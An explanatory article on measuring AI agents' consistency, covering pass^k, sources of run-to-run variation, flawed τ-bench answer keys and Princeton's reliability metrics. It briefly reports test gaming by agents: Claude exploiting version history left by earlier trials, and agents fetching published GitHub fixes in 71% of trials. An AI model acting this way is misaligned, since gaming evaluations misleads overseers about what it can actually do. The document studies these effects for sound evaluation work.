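# Consistency benchmarks for AI agents: building them from usage data and keeping them valid as deployed agents change

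## What a consistency benchmark measures, and what can change under it

A consistency benchmark gives an AI agent the same task many times to test whether it behaves the same way each time. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as looking up records, running programs, and changing database entries, and that chooses each step based on the result of the last. Most benchmarks give an agent one attempt at each task and report the share it passed.

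Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in consistency. For example, two agents might both score 90% on a hundred tasks, but one passes the same 90 tasks every time, while the other has a 90% chance of passing each task on every run. Over eight runs, the first agent passes 90 tasks all eight times, while the second does so on only about 43 tasks on average (0.9 to the eighth power is 0.43). This stricter measure is called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and it comes from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

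*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists consistency under reliability, alongside robustness. Consistency is tested by repeating the same task, and robustness by changing the wording, adding typos or making a tool fail. A deployed agent needs both because real customers rarely repeat one another word for word, but consistency has to be measured first. Otherwise, when an agent fails on a reworded request, there is no way to tell whether the rewording caused the failure or the agent might have failed on an exact repeat too.

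### The parts of a test

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A *task* is one test item with a defined starting state and a rule for success. In one task, a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken, the database holds the order, and the shop's policy allows refunds within thirty days. The agent succeeds if the database ends up with a $60 refund and the support ticket is closed. A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at a task. A *suite* is a collection of tasks, perhaps covering refunds, cancellations and cases that a human should take over.

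The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a refund task with several graders. One checks the final state of the ticket and the refund. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. The task is limited to ten turns, and a second language model scores the replies for empathy and clarity. Checking the final state matters because an agent can write that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

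The *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent did in a trial, including its tool calls in order. The refund agent might read the policy and then look up the order in one trial, but start by asking the customer for a photograph in the next. If both trials end in the correct refund, the agent has consistent outcomes but not very consistent trajectories. Whether that is a fault depends on which step varies. Anthropic advises against grading an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Asking for a photograph in only some trials is fairly harmless, but skipping the identity check in one trial out of ten is a defect, even if the money reaches the right person every time.

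The *harness* is the software around a model that makes it an agent by supplying instructions, tools and memory. Many authors call it a scaffold. A benchmark score always measures the model and harness together.

### Why two trials differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a score for every possible next token, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then usually draws one token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a support agent that has four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate to a human, ask a question, or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of each move is

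p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of the move and T is a setting called temperature. At T = 1 the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates 20%, asks 14% and denies 2%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first figure to 87%; raising T to 2 cuts it to 45%.

Sampling a different output may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can lead an agent to make a different tool call. That call returns different information, and every later step depends on it.

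The refund agent's output can vary between identical runs even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many customers in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The scores for the agent's next token therefore depend very slightly on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. This usually doesn't affect the output, but it can change which token is picked when two scores are nearly tied.

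Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows the size of the effect. Researchers sent an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the underlying routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. A company that uses a model hosted by a provider cannot make this change itself.

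For agents, randomness between runs can change the benchmark score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask an agent to resolve real issues in public Python projects. The study tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Temperature zero, which pushes the model towards its top-scoring token, did not narrow the spread. Qwen3-32B still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting, and DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the same harness.

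Results can also change because of things outside the model. An order database changes between trials, a payment service times out, or midnight passes and the thirty-day window closes. Test designers can remove much of this variation with snapshots and recorded tool responses, provided they also reset the environment before each trial. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

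In conversation tests, a second language model usually plays the customer, and its sampled replies add another source of variation. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) ran the same agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's mean score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated customers. Each customer attempted each task once, so the 15-point range includes some chance variation. The range also measures the difference between simulated customers, which is likely to be larger than the difference between two trials with the same one.

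Their finding about talkative customers bears more directly on consistency. The customers' most common fault was volunteering information, such as a name and phone number, before the agent asked for it. This barely changed how often the agent passed, but in successful trials the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A grader that checks only the final state would miss this difference, and it would show up in a measure of trajectory consistency as a change in the agent, even though the customer caused it.

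### Variation and drift

All of the differences so far are random variation, which can arise between two trials a minute apart even if nobody has changed anything. *Drift* here means a change over time, either in the agent's behaviour or in what users ask of it. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) instead applies the word to differences between repeats of one prompt, so anyone comparing papers has to check which sense each one uses.

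Distinguishing drift from random variation takes repeated trials. Suppose the refund agent passes 93 of 100 tasks in March and 89 in April. If its true chance of passing is 90% on every task, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points, for a single run and about 4.2 points for the difference between two runs. A four-point fall could therefore easily be chance. With five trials per task in each month, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks to about 1.9 points, and the same fall starts to look like drift.

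### What changes around a deployed agent

Five things can change for a deployed agent: the model, the harness and its settings, the serving infrastructure, the outside tools and data, and what users ask for.

A new model is the most obvious change, though its effect can depend on the harness around it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its replacement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the OpenCode harness, the older model passed 19 tasks and the newer one passed 27 in each of its two runs. In another harness, mini-SWE-agent, the older model passed 22 and the newer one passed 21 and then 20. The older model had only one run per harness, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the upgrade improved results in OpenCode and hardly changed them in mini-SWE-agent.

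The harness can change while the model stays the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. These are maxima, so the usual effect may be smaller. Liu and Han object that nearly all published harness comparisons run each model and harness pairing only once, so readers cannot separate the harness's effect from chance. They ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, a median of 13% of results flipped when they swapped the harness, and the median was also 13% when they reran the same one.

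Some pairings of model and harness did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on 445 easier tasks, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit a length limit. A harness update may therefore have no measurable effect on one company's agent and a large effect on another's, and only testing the actual pairing will show which. Small edits matter too. In spring 2026, Anthropic's own tests missed the effects of three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent.

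Serving infrastructure is the hardware and software that runs the model and delivers its answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. Several companies may also serve the same open model, and Epoch AI found that scores on a science quiz differed by provider. Some providers cut answers short. In one case the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the provider, so the low, medium and high settings performed alike.

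Other people or departments control the outside tools and data, and they can change them while the agent stays the same. If the shop shortens its refund window from thirty days to fourteen, the agent must start refusing refunds on twenty-day-old orders. Users' requests also change. If the shop starts selling subscriptions, most of its refund messages will soon be about unwanted renewals rather than kettles.

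### How a benchmark goes stale

A benchmark is *stale* when its scores no longer reflect how the deployed agent performs on the work it is given. Rerunning the benchmark fixes this if only the model or the harness has changed, but not if the cause is saturation, contamination, broken tasks or a mismatch with current use.

A benchmark is *saturated* when leading agents pass nearly every solvable task, so its scores no longer separate them. The latest version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, drops saturated tasks for this reason. A saturated suite can still show that something has broken, because the score falls from 100%. Requiring an agent to pass each task several times in a row delays saturation. An agent that passes each task 98% of the time would score about 98% on a single run, but it would pass only about two thirds of the tasks twenty times in a row.

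*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model recall a solution instead of working it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination as a reason to switch benchmarks. Answers can also leak during the test. When Liu and Han gave their agents web access, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and the researchers discarded those runs.

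*Broken tasks* fail correct work or pass incorrect work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Later audits also found task and scoring problems in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). A sound task can also break later, as the kettle task would if the order were twenty days old and the shop shortened its refund window. Broken tasks are a particular problem for consistency benchmarks because a task that no agent can pass produces the same result every time, which counts as perfect consistency. Anthropic's rule of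 thumb is to suspect the task when a leading model fails it in every one of many trials.

*Mismatch with current use* can occur even when no single task is faulty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that half of that benchmark's issues dated from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django. Each issue may be a fair test of the skill it needs, but the set as a whole resembles few programmers' present work. The shop with its new subscriptions has the same problem. Its kettle tasks still have correct answers and its graders still work, so the mismatch doesn't show in the scores. To find it, someone has to compare the suite with the messages customers are sending now.

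## τ-bench: repeating a task and requiring success every time

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, published τ-bench in June 2024. It contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, the agent talks to a customer, reads and changes records through tools, and must follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, using private instructions that describe what the customer wants and knows.

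In one airline example, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, and will accept a cancellation and a new booking if the airline can't change the ticket. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows customers to cancel them only within 24 hours of booking. The agent looks up the reservation at 3 p.m. on 15 May and finds a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. the previous day, 21 hours earlier. So it has to refuse the change, cancel the ticket and book a new one.

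When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer a particular fact, such as a total price. It does not score the agent's tone or the order of its lookups.

Checking the database matters because many failed trials look successful in the conversation. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office and customer-service tasks that follows τ-bench's design. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, examined 79,853 failed trials on this benchmark. In 85% of them, the agent had finished normally, with a final reply and no open question. In 67%, it had also changed at least one record and received no error from its last tool call.

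An agent that skips a required step, such as getting the customer's explicit agreement before changing a booking, can still pass if the database ends up correct. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, compared trials with reference solutions. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 87%, while extra or missing lookups had no clear effect. Part of this difference comes from the grading method, since making the wrong number of changes will usually leave the database incorrect.

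In 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single trial but under 25% of them eight times in a row.

### pass@k and pass^k

Pass^k is the probability that all k trials at a task succeed, while pass@k is the probability that at least one does. Code generation researchers use pass@k because a programmer can run tests on several candidate programs and keep one that works. Pass^k is closer to what a company needs from a customer service agent, because each customer gets one conversation and every conversation needs to go right.

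If an agent passes a task with probability p, and the trials are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.75 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.6% and pass^4 is 31.6%, so the same agent can look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on the measure.

Nobody knows p, so testers run n trials, count c successes, and estimate

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. Suppose the agent passes 6 trials out of 8. There are 28 possible pairs of trials, and 15 of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. There are 70 possible groups of four, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Here pass@4 comes out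 at 100%, because there were only two failures and any four trials must include a success.

Raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For 6 successes in 8 trials, it gives a pass^4 of 31.6%, while the formula above gives 21.4%. Suppose an agent that passes a task half the time is run on it twice. Its true pass^2 is 25%. Both trials pass a quarter of the time, and exactly one passes half the time. The formula above gives 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise, which averages 25%. Squaring the observed rate gives 1 if both pass, 0.25 if one does and 0 if neither does, which averages 37.5%.

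### From one task to a whole suite

To get pass^k for a suite, testers estimate it for each task and then average the results. Averaging the tasks' success rates first and then raising that average to the power k usually gives a much lower number. Suppose an agent always passes half the tasks and passes each of the others a quarter of the time. Its average success rate is 62.5%. Its pass^3 is (1 + 0.25³) / 2, or 50.8%, whereas 0.625³ is 24.4%.

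The gap comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. For k = 2, pass^k exactly equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of the success rates across tasks. In general, pass^k ranges from the average raised to the power k, if every task is equally hard for the agent, to the average itself, if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. GPT-4o's retail result fits this. If its chance of passing each task had been 61%, it would have passed only about 2% of them eight times in a row.

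In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in everyday jobs such as choosing a restaurant or checking a freight bill. They started from 10.5 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share for research. Software grouped similar requests, and a language model wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 coherent groups. Developers turned these scenarios into 100 tasks, each set in a workspace of files, some outdated or contradictory. Two senior reviewers had to accept each task. Twelve models attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five harnesses, for 53,100 trials in all.

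GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, at 62.5%. It succeeded in at least one of three trials 75.1% of the time and in all three 48.8% of the time. It failed all three 24.9% of the time, so its results were mixed in only about a quarter of cases. If every task had been equally hard for it, the same average would have meant at least one success 95% of the time and three successes only 24% of the time. Across all 59 combinations of model and harness, the mean success rate was 44.4% for a single trial, 61.2% for at least one success in three trials, and 28.2% for success in all three.

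*E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real-world product tasks, shows a similar spread. The top model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, averaged 73.8%. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks, and all three times on 58.8%.

Thinkingbox repeats each task twenty times, starting each trial from a fresh copy of the records. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. They are built from templates of common workflows and filled with synthetic records, so they resemble real work but don't follow any company's actual mix of requests. GPT-5.4 passed 65.36% of trials. Of the 507 tasks, it passed 91.12% at least once in twenty trials, but only 128 (25.25%) all twenty times.

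The counts for four models in Li and colleagues' paper show how little the average tells about the rest:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

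GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have average scores one point apart, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it passed on every attempt and nearly five times as many that it failed on every attempt. A company could send the kinds of request that Astra always fails to human staff and let Astra handle many of the others unsupervised. Kimi-K3 can complete almost every task some of the time, which is more useful where someone checks the result and can ask for another attempt.

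GPT-5.4 has two reported values for pass^20. Microsoft gives 25.25%, the share of tasks with twenty successes in twenty trials. The paper gives 30.62%, because it raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task that the agent passed 19 times out of 20 counts as 36% of a task. Li and colleagues chose this shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. A smaller k would have avoided this problem, since twenty trials are enough for an unbiased estimate of pass^5. The paper's figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is exactly 241 of 507 tasks, so the column seems to mix the two methods, and the counts in the table are safer to compare.

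### What goes into the number besides the agent

A pass^k score is hard to interpret without knowing k. On Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4 beats GPT-6 Astra by seven points on single trials, but Astra leads by 46% to 25% over twenty trials. Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The ranking at k = 1 suits a company that wants to know how many requests the agent will complete this week, while a ranking at large k suits one that wants to know which kinds of request it can stop checking. Comparing scores across benchmarks is even riskier. Astra scored 48.8% on ShellBench with three trials and 45.6% on Thinkingbox with twenty, and those two figures aren't enough to tell on which benchmark it was more consistent.

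Even with k fixed, pass^k combines ability with consistency. An agent that fails every task every time scores zero, even though its results are completely predictable. Researchers at Princeton University report outcome consistency separately on their HAL leaderboard, and an agent can score well on that measure by failing predictably. *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows an agent with 32% accuracy scoring slightly higher than one with 81%. Running enough trials for a stable estimate is a separate problem, which gets harder as k approaches n because each task then contributes little more than a pass or a fail.

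Variation in the simulated customer's behavior also affects the score. On Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer for every agent. Its opening request is fixed, but its later replies are sampled. Li and colleagues therefore describe their results as robustness to a range of conversations. That is reasonable to measure, but readers can't tell from the score how much of the inconsistency came from the agent.

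Some of the variation in the simulated customer's replies comes from mistakes. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 customer replies for invented or contradictory facts, and the models flagged 6.3% of them. Human reviewers upheld only about half of the flags in a sample, so the true rate may be nearer 3%. The share of replies flagged varied by agent, from 0.4% with Qwen3.6-27B to 24% with GPT-5.2. The same simulated customer evidently makes different mistakes when agents ask it different questions. Rare errors matter more as k grows. If the customer ruined one conversation in a hundred, a flawless agent would pass only 82% of tasks twenty times in a row.

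ShellBench has no simulated customer, but a language model grades 90 of its 100 tasks. When the researchers had 40 unchanged pieces of work graded repeatedly, six got both a pass and a fail. An agent that did the same thing three times could therefore appear inconsistent. A database comparison avoids this problem because identical databases always get the same verdict.

ShellBench also defines success strictly, failing a task if any one of its criteria fails. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because the answer did not name the files it relied on. GPT-6.1 Sol left out the file names in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness and in one of nine in OpenClaw. The low pass rate on this task mainly reflects missing citations, not poor restaurant choices. Whether those omissions matter depends on whether users check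 the files.

pass^k leaves out robustness, so *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds reworded requests and tool faults. Nor can a single pass^k score show drift, because testers usually run all the trials close together.

### When the answer key is wrong

Many of τ-bench's tasks were flawed, although everything so far assumes they were sound. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such errors limited any agent's score to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

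Some answer keys broke the benchmark's own policy. The retail policy says that an exchange must be for a different version of the same product, but in one task the key called for exchanging an item for itself. In an airline task, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The key included a $150 certificate even though the customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy failed these tasks every time, so each one lowered its pass^k score by the same amount for every value of k.

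Vague instructions distort a consistency score more. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the grader accepts only one of them. An agent that picks a card at random passes a single trial half the time, but passes four in a row only 6% of the time. It therefore looks unreliable under pass^4 even though it made no mistake.

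Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and filled in the missing details, and the ranking of the models changed. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 came last of three models with 45.3%, behind Qwen3-Thinking at 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 51.3%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking with 58.5%. These are averages over three runs of 50 tasks, so the small original gaps may have been chance, but GPT-5's rise of 34 points is too large to be. Part of that rise may have come from the added details making the instructions easier to follow.

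A case that Anthropic describes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is harder to classify. A customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to change flights, which the policy forbids, and the answer key listed a refusal as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights. This was scored as a failure. Anthropic considers it a better solution for the customer, and it was, though an airline might see it as a loophole to close. The policy as written permitted it, so the answer key was wrong. The task would give a score of zero to a model that found this solution every time and 100% to a less inventive model that always refused.

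Auditors usually find such errors by reading failures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual audits of the airline tasks with checks by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed trial, the models received the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent had really broken a rule. These checks are cheap enough to repeat on every new suite. But the models were instructed to stop if the trial had passed, so the method can't find tasks where bad work passes.

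*Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically generated graders, identifies 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. (These are not the same 24 as on the Princeton list.) The right response to these requests is typically to refuse, and the grader gives the same score to an agent that checks the policy and refuses as to one that does nothing. An agent that always did nothing would therefore have a perfect pass^k on these tasks for any k.

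An agent can also pass because it has seen the answers. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed an agent because the worked examples in its prompt included tasks from the test.

### Repairs and newer versions

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025. It added a telecom domain in which the customer can act as well as talk, so the agent may have to guide the customer through changing phone settings. Cuadron and colleagues point out that this version did not fix the faults in the airline and retail tasks. Amazon then published a corrected edition, τ²-bench Verified, while Princeton HAL simply dropped the suspect tasks, which left 26 of the original 50. Dropping them removes the bad answer keys but makes the score less precise. For an agent that passes 80% of tasks, the standard error of a single run is about 8 points with 26 tasks, compared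 with 6 with 50.

The larger repair came with τ³-bench in March 2026. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, the company incorporated corrections from Amazon's audit and from other users, including Anthropic. These corrections replaced wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous requests and brought the grading closer to the written policies. The repair included more than 75 fixes, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks. Airline task scores from before and after the repair are therefore not comparable, even though they carry the same name.

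Later studies still report faults in the τ-bench family. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. It was marked wrong because the answer key contained 1,628, a total that included the cancelled flights. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, found that invalid tasks lowered the scores of strong models, while a scoring flaw raised the scores of some others.

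With the repairs, Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of airline, retail and telecom tasks on a single trial, which leaves little room to show improvement. τ³-bench therefore added a banking domain, with 97 tasks and 698 documents that the agent has to search for the relevant rules. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of these tasks on a single trial, and its pass^4 was 9.3%. Giving the agent the right documents raised the single-trial figure only to about 40%, so most of the difficulty is in applying the rules rather than finding them. GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, later reached 37.4%.

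A separate set of tests evaluates the agent over the telephone, with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents passed between 26% and 38% of tasks under these conditions, while text agents that reason before answering passed about 85%.

The 80% average on the older domains doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent with that average could have a pass^4 anywhere from 41%, if all the tasks are equally hard for it, to 80%, if it always passes the same 80% of them.

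## Princeton's reliability metrics: outcomes, actions and costs

A low pass^k score can mean that an agent is erratic or that it reliably fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose metrics that separate the two. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, and took four dimensions of reliability from them: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They defined twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Four measure consistency across repeated trials. One compares the trials' outcomes, two compare the agent's actions, and one compares the trials' costs.

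### Outcome consistency

An agent's average score can stay nearly the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well language models operate particle physics software, ran ten models five times on 28 tasks. The standard deviation of a model's average score was about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs passed in some runs and failed in others.

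Outcome consistency is a measure of how far repeated trials at a task all succeed or all fail. If p is the observed success rate on a task, the task scores

(2p − 1)²,

and the suite's score is the average over its tasks. With five trials, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds five times or never, 0.36 if it succeeds four times or once, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times or twice.

The formula comes from the variance of pass/fail results, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when half the trials succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². If the agent's true success rate is p, two trials give the same result with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the score is twice that probability minus 1. A score of 0.36 means that two trials agree 68% of the time.

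Four successes in five runs score 0.36 and five failures score 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a live leaderboard of the results, the least accurate of 15 agents scored 0.80, while an agent with 79.1% accuracy scored 0.81.

However, outcome consistency partly depends on accuracy. An agent with an average success rate of *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², and scores exactly that if every task is equally hard for it. The minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. Some of the gain in consistency that comes with a more accurate model is therefore a result of how the score is calculated.

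The score also depends on the number of trials. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 with five trials and 0.1 with ten, because chance produces some lopsided results. If one agent is scored on five trials and another on ten, the second tends to look less consistent even when the two behave the same.

Older figures for this metric can't be compared with current ones. The preprint's formula used a variance estimate that was too large for the scale, and it gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five attempts scored the same as one with three. Four readers spotted the error, and Princeton University recalculated the scores.

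### Actions and costs

The two trajectory metrics compare the actions an agent takes, whether or not it succeeds. One uses how often each type of action occurs, and the other uses the order. Suppose the refund agent attempts the broken-kettle task three times:

| Trial | Actions, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | read policy, look up order, check identity, refund |
| 2 | look up order, read policy, check identity, refund |
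| 3 | read policy, look up order, look up order again, refund |

The frequency metric turns each trial into a distribution over action types and compares every pair of trials using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is zero for identical distributions and one bit for distributions with nothing in common. For distributions P and Q, with M as their average,

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2,

where H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Trial 1 has four actions with a share of ¼ each, so its entropy is 2 bits. Trial 3 has shares of ¼, ½ and ¼, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average of the two distributions has shares of ¼, ⅜, ⅛ and ¼, and its entropy is 1.906 bits. The divergence is 1.906 − 1.75, or 0.156 bits. Trial 2 diverges from trial 3 by the same amount and from trial 1 by nothing, since it contains the same actions. The average over the three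 pairs is 0.104, and subtracting it from 1 gives a frequency consistency of 0.90.

The order metric uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Trials 1 and 2 are two edits apart, and the longer sequence has four actions, so their distance is 0.5. Trials 1 and 3 are one edit apart (0.25), and trials 2 and 3 are three apart (0.75). Order consistency is one minus the average distance of 0.5, which is also 0.5.

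Trial 3 is the only worrying one, because the agent paid out without checking who the customer was. But the order metric treats the harmless swap in trial 2 as twice as large a difference from trial 1 as the missing identity check in trial 3. Neither metric accounts for which actions matter.

Resource consistency covers resources such as money, time and calls to the model. For each resource, the researchers calculate the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across trials divided by the mean. They average these coefficients, and the score is exp(−average). If four successful refunds cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 20, the mean is 12 cents, the standard deviation is 4 cents, and the score is exp(−1/3), or 0.72. The researchers count only successful trials, so that giving up early isn't mistaken for solving the task efficiently.

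The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources, with the two trajectory metrics averaged first.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 68% when users reword their requests scores 0.85. To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is, then check whether its confidence matches its success rate and is higher on the tasks it got right. For safety, a language model checks the trajectory for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rates their severity. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

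The rewordings imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They hurt several models on GAIA, a set of questions that often require web research, but hardly affected most leading models on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreadings compound less on τ-bench because its set of tools is limited, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start an entirely different search.

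Most models scored close to 1 for withstanding tool faults, but the test may have been too gentle. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of calls. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector itself retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so if the software ran as printed, agents saw an error on roughly 2% of calls.

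On the 20 tasks of *ReliabilityBench*, the success rate of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests included rephrasings, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Among the tool faults, rate limits lowered the success rate most, because agents tended to abandon the task instead of waiting and retrying. However, the success rate was 93.75% with rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts, a difference of only four trials out of 80. Both models in the study are now old, so the drop caused by altered requests is better evidence that the effect exists than of its current size.

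### What the Princeton researchers found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 validation tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Each model attempted every task five times. It also attempted five reworded versions, a version with faults, and a version with renamed fields and different date formats. The researchers set temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those ran with their providers' defaults.

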